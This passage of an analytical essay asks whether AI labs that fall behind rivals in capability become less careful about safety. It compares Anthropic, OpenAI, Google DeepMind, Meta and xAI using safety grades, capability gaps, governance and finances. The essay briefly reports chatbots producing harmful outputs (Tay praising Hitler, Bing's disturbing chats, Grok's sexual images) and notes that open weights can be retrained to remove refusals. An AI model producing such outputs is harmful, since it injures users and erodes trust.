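However, some of the decline came before ChatGPT. Google's ethical AI team lost both its leaders, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, in a dispute almost two years earlier, in the winter of 2020–21. Many of the critics in Insurance Journal's account had worked on AI ethics and may have resented losing influence. Other employees thought Bard had gone through enough checks and was safer than competing chatbots.

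It is also doubtful that Google's best model was less capable than OpenAI's. Grant and Metz wrote that Google already had a chatbot that could rival ChatGPT. Bard launched on a lightweight version of LaMDA, and Pichai said Google was deliberately waiting to connect it to more capable models. By those accounts, Google was behind in products but perhaps level in capability.

But OpenAI was also holding back a model. Testers had access to GPT-4 for up to six months before its release in March 2023, according to Windows Central, so it probably existed by the autumn of 2022. Google may have been behind in capability without knowing it.

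Either way, its managers were reacting to ChatGPT's popularity. The case is therefore stronger evidence that companies loosen their standards when they lose the public's attention than that they do so when they fall behind in ECI points. An analyst who compared the two companies' public chatbots in early December 2022 would have found that the company that was behind was more cautious. By the following March, that difference had shrunk or disappeared. An analyst who looked at only one of those dates would have missed the company's change in behaviour.

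Google's loss was temporary. By May 2026 its chatbot, now called Gemini, had 900 million regular users, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Google is starting to win the AI race* (2026).

### Anthropic's unreleased chatbot

Anthropic also had a chatbot before ChatGPT and held it back, with fewer business reasons to do so. It had no advertising to protect and, with about 50 employees, far more to gain from a hit. Perrigo's *Inside Anthropic* reports that the company finished training its first Claude in the summer of 2022. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, decided to continue internal safety tests instead of releasing it because he feared setting off a race to build bigger and possibly more dangerous systems. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, the same month Google opened Bard to the public.

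Perrigo estimates that the decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. In February 2026, Amodei called it "very commercially expensive" and said it had probably given away the lead in consumer AI, NDTV reported. He thought the world had gained a few months from the decision.

Those billions depend on whether Claude would have caught on as ChatGPT did, which nobody can know, and a company of 50 might have struggled to serve millions of users. The decision also helped Anthropic by convincing many people who worried about AI that the company would put safety before money. Still, this is the clearest known case of a lab losing its position through caution, because the company had a working model to sell and gave danger as its reason.

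Like Google, Anthropic released its model after a rival's launch, but Amodei's explanation is different. He had held Claude back to avoid starting a race, and that reason no longer applied once ChatGPT had started one. Anthropic wrote in March 2023 that it had begun deploying Claude now that the gap between Claude and the best public models was smaller. On this reasoning, the same release added less danger in 2023 than it would have in 2022, so a lab could go ahead with it without becoming less careful.

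Google and Anthropic made the decision differently. Reviewers at Google said that Bard was not ready and were overruled. Neither Amodei nor Perrigo describes anything similar at Anthropic, though Amodei is hardly an impartial witness to his own decision. The dates alone would make both companies look like labs that dropped their caution after falling behind.

### How much time precautions cost

Caution can explain why some labs are months behind only if it delays them by months. Spending on testing seems far too small to do that. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates the annual budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test AI models for dangerous abilities, at $5 million and $15 million. It supposes that OpenAI might have to pay $25 million to do the same work itself. The post puts the cost of training GPT-6 at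 $25 billion to $75 billion, so the tests would add at most 0.1%. People at AI labs told the blogger that staff, complexity and delay cost more than the tests, and suggested 1% of training costs for everything together. Outside audits and a system for tracking chips might add another 1%.

The same post equates ten times as much computing power with a lead of one to two years. If a lab gives up a share x of its computing power for the sake of precautions, it falls behind by

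time lost = log₁₀(1 / (1 − x)) × (1 to 2 years)

If a lab gives up an estimated 1% of its computing power for precautions, it falls about two to three days behind. If that estimate is too low by a factor of ten, the lab falls 17 to 33 days behind. To fall five and a half months behind, as xAI was on the ECI in March 2026, a lab would have to give up between 41% and 65% of its computing power. The estimate relies on one blogger's rough figures, which cover the kind of testing that recent laws require but leave out much of what a very careful lab might do. Still, it would have to be too low by a factor of about 40 or more for precautions to explain a gap that large.

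But delaying a release for testing can make a lab look behind. GPT-4 went through six months of testing, while testers of OpenAI's later model o3 had only days, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, which cites the *Financial Times*. The top ECI score rises by about 14 points a year, so a lab that tests for six months while its rivals test for a few days will look about 7 points behind them, even if it trains equally good models at the same time. That is slightly more than the 6.5-point gap between xAI and OpenAI in March.

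Waiting for longer tests can be worthwhile. Testers found dangerous capabilities in GPT-4 two months into testing, according to Windows Central, and a test lasting only days might have missed them.

How much a wait sets a lab back depends on what the lab does in the meantime. While a finished model sits in testing, the staff can train the next one. If a lab does this every time, its public models stay six months behind but don't slip further. A pause in training, such as the delay of at least six weeks that Anthropic announced in November 2026, pushes back every later model too, unless the lab makes up the time. A wait can also do lasting damage if the lab loses customers whose payments would have bought chips. Losing the consumer lead may have had that effect on Anthropic, though the company raised money from investors instead.

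Long delays can therefore produce gaps of several months, but only between labs that differ greatly in how long they wait. Nothing suggests that long delays put xAI or Meta behind. xAI released Grok 4 without the usual safety report, which would be strange if long safety tests were slowing it down. Anthropic better fits the description of a slower, more careful lab. It had the best grade in June 2026 and was 3.4 months behind OpenAI. If caution accounts for some of that gap, comparing the two labs slightly understates the effect of falling behind.

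### Whether carelessness pays

Amodei has compared the industry to a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does best by acting selfishly, although both would be better off if neither did. Perrigo reports that, in Amodei's view, the market rewards companies that take risks and punishes responsible ones. Taken further, the argument is that careful labs release later and turn down some business, so investors prefer their rivals. The rivals use the money to buy more chips and build better models, which attract more investment. Over time the least careful labs would take the lead, which would make c negative.

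Some events are consistent with the idea that caution can weaken a lab's position. Two of the people who built LaMDA left Google because it refused to release the model. The Next Web reported that in 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought assurances that Claude would not be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic's caution thus endangered its permission to sell to a large customer.

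Anthropic's later success is the main evidence against the argument. Perrigo wrote that by 2024 it had raised more than $7 billion, and its Claude 3 was by some measures the most capable public model. Fortune has since described it as one of the fastest-growing businesses in the world. In November 2026, the lab with the best safety grade set the record on the ECI. Jack Clark, another co-founder, told Perrigo that Anthropic's essential bet was that safer technology would make more money.

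Anthropic's success is only one case, so it does not prove Clark's theory. The company may have succeeded because of its researchers and despite its caution, and it weakened its pledge to pause as it rose. But its rise would be hard to explain if caution put labs at a heavy disadvantage in the market.

The evidence that carelessness holds labs back is also mixed. Microsoft had to withdraw its chatbot Tay in 2016 after users got it to praise Hitler, and Google employees were still worried by the episode years later. But when Microsoft's new Bing chatbot had disturbing conversations with users in February 2023, the company limited the length of chats and kept it running. Carelessness can also drive staff away. El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi, a research scientist, told Bloomberg that he had left Google that month because it refused to deal with ethical problems directly. Within about 15 months, Google lost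 both him and researchers who found it too cautious.

In the summer of 2026, the correlation between the nine labs' safety grades and their ECI scores was 0.90. If this second kind of reverse causation explained all of it, with no confounders and no effect of position on care, carelessness would have to account for about 0.90², or 81%, of the variation in how far behind the labs were. This is only a rough guide, because it treats a rank correlation as an ordinary one. Money, chips, talent and luck would account for only the other 19%. Meta alone makes this hard to believe, because Muse Spark closed most of Meta's gap in a single step, and nobody has suggested that Meta had suddenly become so much more careful.

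## Differences in governance, money, products and law

xAI and Meta trail the leading three labs, and they are also the only two of the five American labs whose chief executives control most of the shareholder votes. Each also builds its chatbot into social networks that it owns. Differences like these could lower a lab's safety grade even if nobody were racing.

The table compares the five labs as of late 2026. Google DeepMind, Meta's AI group and xAI don't publish their own accounts, so the table gives the parent company's revenue for the first two and the revenue of SpaceX's AI business for xAI.

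| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Public benefit corporation, listed since November 2026 | Public benefit corporation under a nonprofit | Part of Alphabet, a listed company | Listed company | Part of SpaceX, listed since June 2026 |
| Who can overrule the chief executive | A board on which a trust elects the majority | A board that the nonprofit appoints | Alphabet's board, and its two founders, who hold about half the votes | Nobody; Mark Zuckerberg holds about 61% of the votes | Nobody; Musk elects most of the board |
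| Revenue | $17.0 billion (third quarter of 2026) | About $13 billion (2025) | About $400 billion (2025) | About $200 billion (2025) | $7.6 billion (third quarter of 2026) |
| Main funding | Investors, business sales | Investors, subscriptions | Advertising | Advertising | Investors, satellite internet, computing leases |
| Rank in computing power, early 2026 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Main customers | Businesses, programmers | Consumers, businesses | Users of Google's products, cloud customers | Users of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp | Users of X, programmers, companies renting computing power |
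| Model weights | Closed | Best models closed, some smaller ones open | Best models closed, some smaller ones open | Llama open, Muse Spark closed | Current Grok closed, some older versions open |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | Signed | Signed | Signed | Refused | Signed the safety chapter only |

### Who can overrule the chief executive

SpaceX and Anthropic have almost opposite rules for choosing a board. At SpaceX, holders of a class of shares with ten votes each have the sole right to elect most of the directors, according to its listing prospectus, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Musk controls that class. He is chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman, and he held 85.1% of all votes before the listing, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the directors. Its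 trustees have no financial stake in the company, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

Suppose a lab's head of safety thinks a model isn't ready, but the chief executive wants to release it. At Anthropic, she could in principle appeal to directors the chief executive did not choose. At xAI, she would be appealing to a board that Musk can replace, which would be true even if xAI had the best model in the world.

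The Trust is weaker than this suggests. Anthropic's seven remaining co-founders jointly hold a share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, which he considers a good governance body but not an AI safety body. A board may also be unable to use its formal powers in a crisis. OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days, after most of the staff had threatened to leave.

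Public benefit corporation status guarantees even less. It lets directors weigh a public purpose against profit but doesn't make them answerable to the public, as Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains. xAI also started as a benefit corporation, in Nevada, and had given up that status by May 2024.

Control by one person ties a lab's precautions to that person's judgment, so founder-controlled labs should differ more from one another without necessarily doing worse on average. A founder with most of the votes can insist on six months of testing even if every other shareholder objects. Meta's safety grade is twice xAI's, although Zuckerberg and Musk have similar power.

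The Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave Anthropic a B for governance, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, Meta a D+ and xAI an F, the same order as the overall grades. But they urged OpenAI to end its leaders' power to override its Safety Advisory Group, and found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could stop a release against the executives' wishes. If two of the three leading labs also lack a clear internal veto, that can't be the whole reason Meta and xAI do worse.

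### What customers and users reward

Businesses have reasons to ask an AI supplier for assurance, which people using free chatbots rarely do. According to *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026), Anthropic warned investors that AI agents could expose customers to legal obligations, security failures and liabilities that insurance may not cover. A bank that lets Claude work unsupervised for weeks will want to know how Anthropic tested it, and can switch suppliers if the answer is poor.

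A social network earns money from attention, and provocative posts attract it. X and Grok together had about 550 million monthly users in March 2026, of whom 117 million used Grok's AI features, according to SpaceX's prospectus. If Grok says something outrageous, people share it and argue about it on X, which brings in some revenue even as it damages the company's reputation. The network's owner therefore has a motive to keep its chatbot loosely restrained, whether or not a rival has a better one.

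If products were the main explanation, Meta and xAI should do much worse than the others on harm to users but about as well on testing whether their models can help with weapons or hacking, which has little to do with social media. As a rough check, the institute's letter grades can be converted to numbers. Meta and xAI then average 1.9 points below the leading three for current harms, 1.3 points below for risk assessment and 1.0 points below for safety frameworks. Products may explain some of why the gap is wider for current harms, but they are a poor explanation for the gap in risk assessment.

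A lab's earlier choices can also affect who its customers are. By holding back its chatbot in 2022, Anthropic probably gave up its chance to lead the consumer market, which may be one reason it now depends on businesses. If those businesses keep Anthropic careful today, its caution in 2022 is partly responsible.

### Weights that nobody can recall

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. A lab that keeps them private can repair or withdraw the model after release. Once thousands of people have downloaded the weights, the lab can't recall them, and anyone who has them can retrain the model to stop refusing requests. A lab that publishes weights therefore needs stronger precautions than a lab with an equally capable closed model, and is more reckless if it takes only the same ones.

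Meta published the weights of its Llama models but not those of Muse Spark, so by the time of the 2026 grades it differed less from the leading labs in this respect. Publishing weights may also be a response to being behind, since a lab whose model isn't good enough to charge for can still attract developers by giving it away. If so, open weights are a mediator, and comparing only labs with closed weights would miss part of the effect of being behind.

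### Laws that all five labs share

California's frontier AI law covers all five labs. Since January 2026, it has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The European Union's AI Act applies to anyone who offers general-purpose models in the EU. A law that binds all five labs equally can't explain why they differ, though it can make them more alike. The Future of Life Institute noted that all five published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Strict law at home doesn't guarantee a good grade, since the French lab Mistral came last of the nine labs graded.

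Some legal duties depend on how capable a model is. According to the institute's report, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 within days of its release in June 2026, citing national security, and similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol. The government had less reason to restrict a weaker model. Leading labs may therefore take more precautions than trailing labs partly because officials require them to, even if no trailing lab cuts corners. A test of whether falling behind makes managers careless has to separate the precautions that labs choose from those that governments impose.

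### Behind, but not short of money

A lab can trail because it lacks money and computing power, but xAI and Meta have trailed with plenty of both. FutureSearch's *Top Frontier AI Labs and Models in 2026*, a forecaster's assessment from early in the year, ranked Google first for computing power, followed by xAI, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. It ranked Anthropic first for model quality, followed by Google, OpenAI, xAI and Meta. The rank correlation between the two lists is −0.3.

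The correlation between computing power and the 2026 safety grades is −0.7. Labs with more computing power tended to have worse grades, although five randomly ordered labs would produce a correlation at least that negative about one time in nine. The ranking of computing power is one forecaster's judgment, not a count of chips, but it does not support the idea that xAI and Meta neglect safety because they lack resources.

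xAI even had computing power to rent out. Axios reported that Anthropic had signed a contract to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for it. SpaceX's AI business took in $7.56 billion in the third quarter, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026). Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, attributed the growth to computing leases, the purchase of Cursor and Grok. At the full contract rate, Anthropic alone would have paid about half of that revenue. The lab with the best safety grade of the five was thus a major customer of the lab with the worst.

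In the first quarter of 2026, SpaceX's AI business had revenue of $818 million and spent $7.7 billion on equipment and buildings, more than nine times as much. Over the same three months, SpaceX's cash fell from $24.75 billion to $15.85 billion, and it had $29.1 billion of debt, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing*. It raised $75 billion by going public in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). xAI's managers may therefore have felt some pressure to save money in the months before June 3, when the evidence for the grades ends, and probably less afterwards.

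Anthropic had the opposite problem, with plenty of cash but too few chips. Mowshowitz put its cash at $131 billion in October 2026, out of $141 billion raised, and its own listing in November brought in another $81.3 billion. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reported that Anthropic went from a $974 million profit in the second quarter to a loss in the third because of about $5 billion in short-term computing costs.

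"Resources" can thus mean at least three things: cash, chips, and the ability to raise more of either. Ranking the labs by any of these gives a different order from ranking them by capability. Some leading labs have few chips and some trailing labs have many, so it is possible in principle to separate the effects of position from those of resources.

### What a lack of money does to safety

Evidence from other industries suggests that a shortage of money can make companies less safe even without a race. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, matched injury records from 25,380 American workplaces with the accounts of the 2,251 companies that owned them, for 2002 to 2009. They reasoned that spending on safety pays off slowly and is hard to justify with figures, so a company short of money may cut it early, even if it would have paid for itself.

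Cohn and Wardlaw first compared each workplace with itself over time, using workplaces that appeared more than once in the data. When the owner's debt rose by one standard deviation, or about 22 cents per dollar of assets, the injury rate in the following year was higher by 5.6% of its average. The increase was 6.5% for injuries that caused at least one missed day of work. Injury rates were related to past debt but not to future debt, which is some evidence that the injuries did not cause the debt.

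Companies with more cash had fewer injuries, but that link disappeared once Cohn and Wardlaw compared each workplace only with itself over time. The cash-rich companies apparently ran safer workplaces for some other reason. Comparing AI labs with one another at a single date could likewise make a lab's position in the race seem to affect its safety when something else explains the difference.

For stronger evidence, they looked at three events that changed the cash flow of some companies and not others. They matched the affected workplaces with similar unaffected ones and calculated

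effect = change in injuries at affected workplaces − change at unaffected workplaces

Subtracting the second change removes the effect of anything that altered injury rates everywhere, such as a recession. The last column below scales each result to a one-standard-deviation change in cash flow.

| Event | Affected workplaces | Estimated effect on injuries |
|---|---|---|
| A tax break in 2004 for bringing foreign profits home | Those of companies with profits abroad | 8.7% fewer after a gain in cash |
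| The credit crisis of 2007–08 | Those of companies with a lot of debt falling due | 11.9% more after a loss of cash |
| Swings in the oil price, 2002–09 | Non-oil workplaces of oil producers | 8.4% fewer after a gain in cash |

Each of the three comparisons has weaknesses. In the credit crisis, the two groups differed even after matching, and their injury rates were already diverging beforehand. The oil comparison covers only 150 affected workplaces at 19 companies. The tax break gives the cleanest comparison, but its result was no longer significant in one of Cohn and Wardlaw's two statistical models when they matched workplaces only within the same industry. They rely mainly on the agreement between the three, because a single hidden cause could explain all the results only if it acted through foreign profits, maturing debt and oil.

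*Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) later found that workplaces also became more dangerous when creditors stepped in after a company broke the terms of its loans. Pressure to cut costs can evidently do harm even when it comes from lenders rather than competitors.

A trailing AI lab that loses investors might therefore become careless just because it lacks money. But the effects in these studies are modest, at around 10%, and the $25 million that the Astral Codex Ten post allowed for a year of testing is 0.3% of what SpaceX's AI business invested in the first quarter of 2026. Lack of money is a better explanation for carelessness at a struggling start-up than at xAI, and it doesn't explain carelessness at Meta.

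If money makes labs more careful, the wealth of Meta and xAI should have raised their grades. Their record would then look worse when compared with equally wealthy leading labs, so leaving money out of the analysis hides part of any effect of a lab's position.

### What to hold fixed

A difference between two labs may be a confounder, which should be controlled for, or a mediator, which should not, depending on when and why it arose.

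Suppose a lab falls five months behind and, to catch up, moves most of its safety staff to product work, which lowers its grade by 0.6 points. It also shortens its tests, which lowers the grade by another 0.2, so the total effect of falling behind is 0.8 points. An analyst who compares this lab only with labs whose safety teams are just as small will find an effect of 0.2 points and conclude that falling behind hardly matters.

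But if the lab never had much of a safety team because its founder never wanted one, we would wrongly attribute the effects of that earlier choice to the lab's competitive position if we ignored the team's size. xAI's apparent lack of a meaningful safety team in 2026 could reflect either its founder's attitude or cuts made because it was behind. Controlling for the team's size before the lab fell behind would account for the founder's attitude without removing the effect of any later cuts.

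For most of the other differences, too, a study should control for what was there before the lab's position changed, but not for what came after.

| Difference | When it arose | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form at founding | Before the lab had a position in the race | Hold fixed |
| Control of the votes | Before Meta and xAI entered the language-model race | Hold fixed |
| Cash and chips at the start of the period | Before the change in position | Hold fixed |
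| Investment gained or lost afterwards | After it | Leave free |
| Ownership of a social network | Before; Musk bought Twitter, now X, in 2022 and founded xAI in 2023 | Hold fixed |
| Open weights | Often as a response to being behind | Leave free |
| Duties triggered by a model's capability | After it | Leave free, but report separately |
| Signing a voluntary safety code | At any time | Count it as a precaution |

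Anthropic's governance has to be split between two rows. The company first organised itself as a public benefit corporation and then added its Long-Term Benefit Trust, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The original legal form is a possible confounder. A safeguard that a lab adds later may partly be a response to the race, and controlling for it could hide a case where competition made a lab more careful.

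Signing the EU code belongs in the last row because a position effect would change whether a lab signs. An analyst who compared only labs that had signed would be selecting them by how careful they are, which is the outcome the analyst is trying to measure.

### Five labs and four differences

Statisticians usually handle confounders with a regression, which estimates the effect of each difference with the others held fixed. In a simple regression across the five labs, each extra month behind the leader in June 2026 goes with a safety grade 0.18 points lower. Meta and xAI are on average 4.8 months further behind than the leading three, which corresponds to a grade 0.88 points lower, or about two-thirds of the 1.33-point difference between the two groups' grades.

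Adding a variable for whether a lab owns a social network (1 if it does, 0 if it doesn't, not counting YouTube as one) changes the slope to −0.045. Position now accounts for only 0.22 points, and owning a social network for the other 1.12. The 95% confidence interval for the slope runs from −0.49 to +0.40, so over 4.8 months the data are consistent with anything from a fall of 2.4 points to a rise of 1.9, on a scale only 4.3 points long.

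Meta and xAI are also the only two labs whose chief executive controls most of the votes, and the only two that didn't sign the whole EU code. A variable for either trait would contain the same zeros and ones, so it would give the same 1.12 points. The regression therefore can't separate the effects of the social network, the founder's control and the attitude to regulation, even with more accurate safety grades.

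A regression on five grades can't adjust for all four kinds of difference at once, because it would have to estimate a baseline, a position effect and an effect for each difference, which makes six unknowns. If the four differences each varied in their own way across the labs, an analyst could choose any position effect, including zero, and find values for the other unknowns that reproduce all five grades exactly. Adding the four other companies the institute graded would give nine grades for six unknowns, but it would also bring in Chinese and French law and much smaller budgets.

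The usual alternative to estimating the effect of each difference is matching, which pairs labs that are alike in most respects but differ in competitive position. The three closest pairs follow.

| Pair | What they share | Extra months behind | Difference in grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, compared with OpenAI | Legal form, reliance on investors, business customers | 3.4 | +0.38 |
| Meta, compared with Google DeepMind | Advertising revenue, many chips, founders with large voting power | 1.7 | −0.69 |
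| xAI, compared with Meta | A chief executive with most of the votes, social networks, many chips | 0.4 | −0.67 |

The second pair fits a position effect, since Meta is further behind than Google DeepMind and has a lower grade. But xAI's grade is lower than Meta's by almost the same amount, even though those two were practically level. Some difference other than position, such as the views of Musk and Zuckerberg or the fact that only Meta answered the institute's questionnaire, can evidently move a grade by two-thirds of a point. Such a difference might also explain the gap between Google DeepMind and Meta. Calculated per month, the three pairs give effects of +0.11, −0.41 and −1.7, which can't all be estimates of the same thing.

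Comparing two labs is more useful for ruling out bold claims than for measuring an effect. Anthropic was further behind than OpenAI but had the higher grade, so a lab can trail by a few months without being the less careful of the two.

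## Comparing a lab with itself as its position changes

Musk controlled xAI in both December 2025 and July 2026. If xAI's safety grade changed between those dates, his long-standing attitude to risk can't be the reason, because it didn't change. A within-lab comparison controls for everything about a lab that stays fixed, including things nobody has thought to measure. This helps when there are only five labs and they differ in too many ways to adjust for.

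The logic is easiest to see if a lab's grade at a given date is a sum:

grade = lab's baseline + date's effect + b × gap + everything else

The baseline covers the lab's permanent features, such as its founder, and the date's effect covers anything that shifts every lab's grade together, such as a harsher set of reviewers. The position effect is b, which is negative if falling behind lowers the grade. Subtracting a lab's earlier grade from its later one cancels the baseline. Subtracting the average change at other labs then cancels the date's effect, as in Cohn and Wardlaw's comparison of workplaces. Economists call the result a difference-in-differences.

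Other changes do not cancel out if they happened at only one lab. A lab may get a new head of AI, or a new law may place stricter requirements on it than on its rivals. Its models may become more dangerous, so the same tests protect less. The graders may also start asking about something that one lab does badly.

### Five labs, four editions

The Future of Life Institute has published its AI Safety Index four times. Hardin (2024) announced the first edition on December 11, 2024, in *Major AI Companies Have 'Significant Gaps' in Safety Measures*. The table shows each lab's grades from *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025) and the two later editions, with the lab's gap in ECI points in brackets.

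| Lab | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 (2.4) | 2.64 (4.5) | 2.67 (3.4) | 2.66 (4.0) |
| OpenAI | 1.32 (0) | 2.10 (0) | 2.31 (0) | 2.28 (0) |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 (4.0) | 1.76 (1.7) | 2.08 (4.5) | 2.01 (7.1) |
| Meta | 0.65 (7.7) | 1.06 (14.5) | 1.10 (17.3) | 1.32 (9.2) |
| xAI | 0.75 (5.9) | 1.23 (6.5) | 1.17 (3.4) | 0.65 (9.6) |

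All the gaps come from one set of scores that Epoch AI compiled in September 2026. Each gap is between a lab's best model and the best model from any lab on the day the institute stopped collecting evidence for each later edition (June 24, 2025, November 8, 2025 and June 3, 2026). For the first edition, the comparison uses the models available just before publication. Epoch's score for Grok-2 is for a version dated one day after that edition, but xAI had first released the model in August.

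The institute changed its indicators, using 33 in July 2025, 35 in December 2025 and 37 in July 2026. In the second half of 2025 it dropped two tests of how well models resist attack, moved lobbying from the governance domain to information sharing, and began giving credit for signing the EU code. The two indicators it added in 2026 cover major safety incidents and military use.

The review panel also changed. It had six members in July 2025 and eight in December 2025. Two of the eight then left, and Robert Trager, who developed race models with Stafford and colleagues, joined. If all seven reviewers in 2026 graded every domain, replacing one with someone who graded xAI a full letter lower would reduce its score by 0.14 points. Not every reviewer grades every domain, so one reviewer can change the score by more than that.

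A change that affects all labs equally doesn't bias the comparison if each lab's change is measured against the others'. From the first edition to the second, the leading three gained 0.50 points on average, Meta 0.41 and xAI 0.48. xAI had only kept pace with the others, but anyone who looked at it alone would think it had become much more careful in early 2025.

### Meta's rise and xAI's fall

The last two editions give the most interesting comparison, because Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh while the top three stayed almost still. Anthropic lost 0.01 points, OpenAI 0.03 and Google DeepMind 0.07, an average of 0.04. Removing that common change gives

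Meta: +0.22 − (−0.04) = +0.26

xAI: −0.52 − (−0.04) = −0.48

Changes in each lab's gap to the front also need to be compared with the average change at the leading three labs. Those three fell back by an average of 1.1 points, nearly all of it because of Google DeepMind. Meta moved 8.1 points closer to the front, or 9.2 relative to that average, and xAI fell 6.2 points further behind, or 5.1 relative to the average.

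Meta's grade rose as it caught up and xAI's fell as it dropped behind, as we would expect if the claim is true. This is better evidence for an effect of position than any comparison of the two labs with the leaders, because Zuckerberg controlled Meta and Musk controlled xAI throughout those seven months.

The size of the effect differs between the two labs, though. Each point of gap goes with a difference of 0.03 points in grade at Meta and 0.09 at xAI, three times as much. An older set of Epoch AI scores would widen this difference, because it puts Meta's gap in mid-2026 at about 4 points instead of 9, so the same rise in grade would be spread over a larger recovery.

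It is also uncertain how far xAI slipped. Grok 4.3, from April 2026, scored three points lower on the ECI than its predecessor, Grok 4.20. But the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis scored it four points higher than Grok 4.20 on its Intelligence Index, and just above Meta's Muse Spark (*xAI has launched Grok 4.3*, 2026). In March 2026, users on Arena were rating xAI second among all labs.

### Which grades moved

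The letter grades below, from the two latest editions, show what changed in each of the six domains. The last column converts the leading three labs' letters to numbers and averages the change, which is only a rough measure.

| Domain | Meta | xAI | Leading three, average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | D to D+ | D to D− | −0.47 |
| Current harms | D+ to D− | F to F | +0.23 |
| Safety frameworks | D+ to C− | D+ to D | +0.03 |
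| Existential safety | F to F | F to F | +0.20 |
| Governance | D to D+ | D to F | 0 |
| Information sharing | D− to D+ | C to D | 0 |

xAI lost a full point in governance and another in information sharing, which make up about three-quarters of its fall. These are the domains that depend most on what a company tells the institute, and 2026 was the year in which xAI stopped answering the questionnaire and Meta started again. Several of the questions are about whistleblowing policies, which count towards governance.

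Repeating the subtraction on only the other four domains reduces Meta's gain from 0.26 points to 0.03 and xAI's loss from 0.48 to 0.15.

Risk assessment is the domain closest to the claim because it covers the tests a lab runs before release. If falling behind had made xAI cut its testing, the effect should show up here. xAI's grade fell by one step, or 0.3 points, while the two top labs, Anthropic and OpenAI, each fell from B to C+, or 0.7 points. But xAI started with a lower grade, so it had less room to fall. In current harms it already had an F, so the scandal over Grok's sexual images, which came after the cutoff for the 2025 evidence, could hardly lower its grade.

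Even if a lab leaves questionnaires unanswered because it is too busy trying to catch up, as a defender of the claim could argue, it takes other evidence to show that the lab has also become more reckless.

### When Meta was behind

The gaps in the first table are snapshots, and the timing of the 2026 one favors Meta. The institute closed its evidence 56 days after Meta released Muse Spark. Artificial Analysis (2026) wrote that this single release "essentially closes the gap" to the front. For the 151 days before the release, Meta's best model on the ECI was still Llama 4 Maverick. Just before the release, Meta trailed by 25.5 points, more than at any of the four snapshots.

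Averaging the gap over every day between two cut-off dates tells a different story.

| Lab | Average gap, June 24 to November 8, 2025 | Average gap, November 8, 2025 to June 3, 2026 | Change in grade, minus the leaders' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 16.2 | 18.6 | +0.26 |
| xAI | 3.0 | 7.3 | −0.48 |

Measured this way, Meta fell further behind and its grade rose, which is the opposite of what the claim predicts. Only xAI still fits.

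Which version is right depends on when Meta made its decisions and what its managers knew, which only dated internal documents could show. If Meta wrote its fuller safety framework while Llama 4 was its best public model, it became more careful, at least on paper, when it was furthest behind. But its managers will have seen Muse Spark's results before April and may already have felt they were catching up.

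Precautions also take time, since a lab has to hire people and write procedures, so an analyst should measure the gap at an earlier date than the grade. This order also guards against reverse causation. Pairing each change in grade with the change in gap one edition earlier reverses the result for both labs. xAI had narrowed its gap by 3.1 points in the edition before its grade fell sharply, and Meta had fallen another 2.8 points behind before its grade rose.

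### What else changed at the two labs

Meta rebuilt its AI operation between the failure of Llama 4 and the release of Muse Spark. Zuckerberg put $14.3 billion into Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead the effort, according to Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026). Wang had already written with Hendrycks and Schmidt about losing control of AI. Comparing Meta before and after the rebuilding holds the founder constant but not the person running the lab from day to day. A new leader with new staff could improve both a company's models and its safety paperwork, even if neither affected the other.

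The new team also kept Muse Spark's weights private. In December 2025 the reviewers had urged Meta to be more cautious about releasing weights, so this decision removed one of their complaints. If Meta kept the weights private because it had caught up, its position would have affected its behavior, but through business strategy and not through any new concern for safety.

Eight of xAI's co-founders left between the start of the year and the end of March, and the company became part of SpaceX. Losing senior researchers could weaken both a lab's models and its precautions. Joining SpaceX might also explain some of the drop in governance, since the reviewers consider whether a company's legal structure puts safety ahead of profit.

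The law changed for every lab as California's disclosure law took effect and the European Union's deadlines approached. For the first time, the institute also gave its reviewers a summary of American state laws, including those of California, New York and Illinois, as a baseline for judging the companies. Subtracting the leaders' change removes the effect of a new law only if the law affects every lab equally. A duty to publish a safety framework affects a lab without a good one much more than a lab that already has one, so it should have lifted both Meta and xAI relative to the leading three. Meta's grade for its framework did rise, from D+ to C−. xAI's fell, although xAI had signed the safety chapter of the EU code and Meta had refused to sign any of the code. The laws may have helped Meta, but they make xAI's decline harder to explain.

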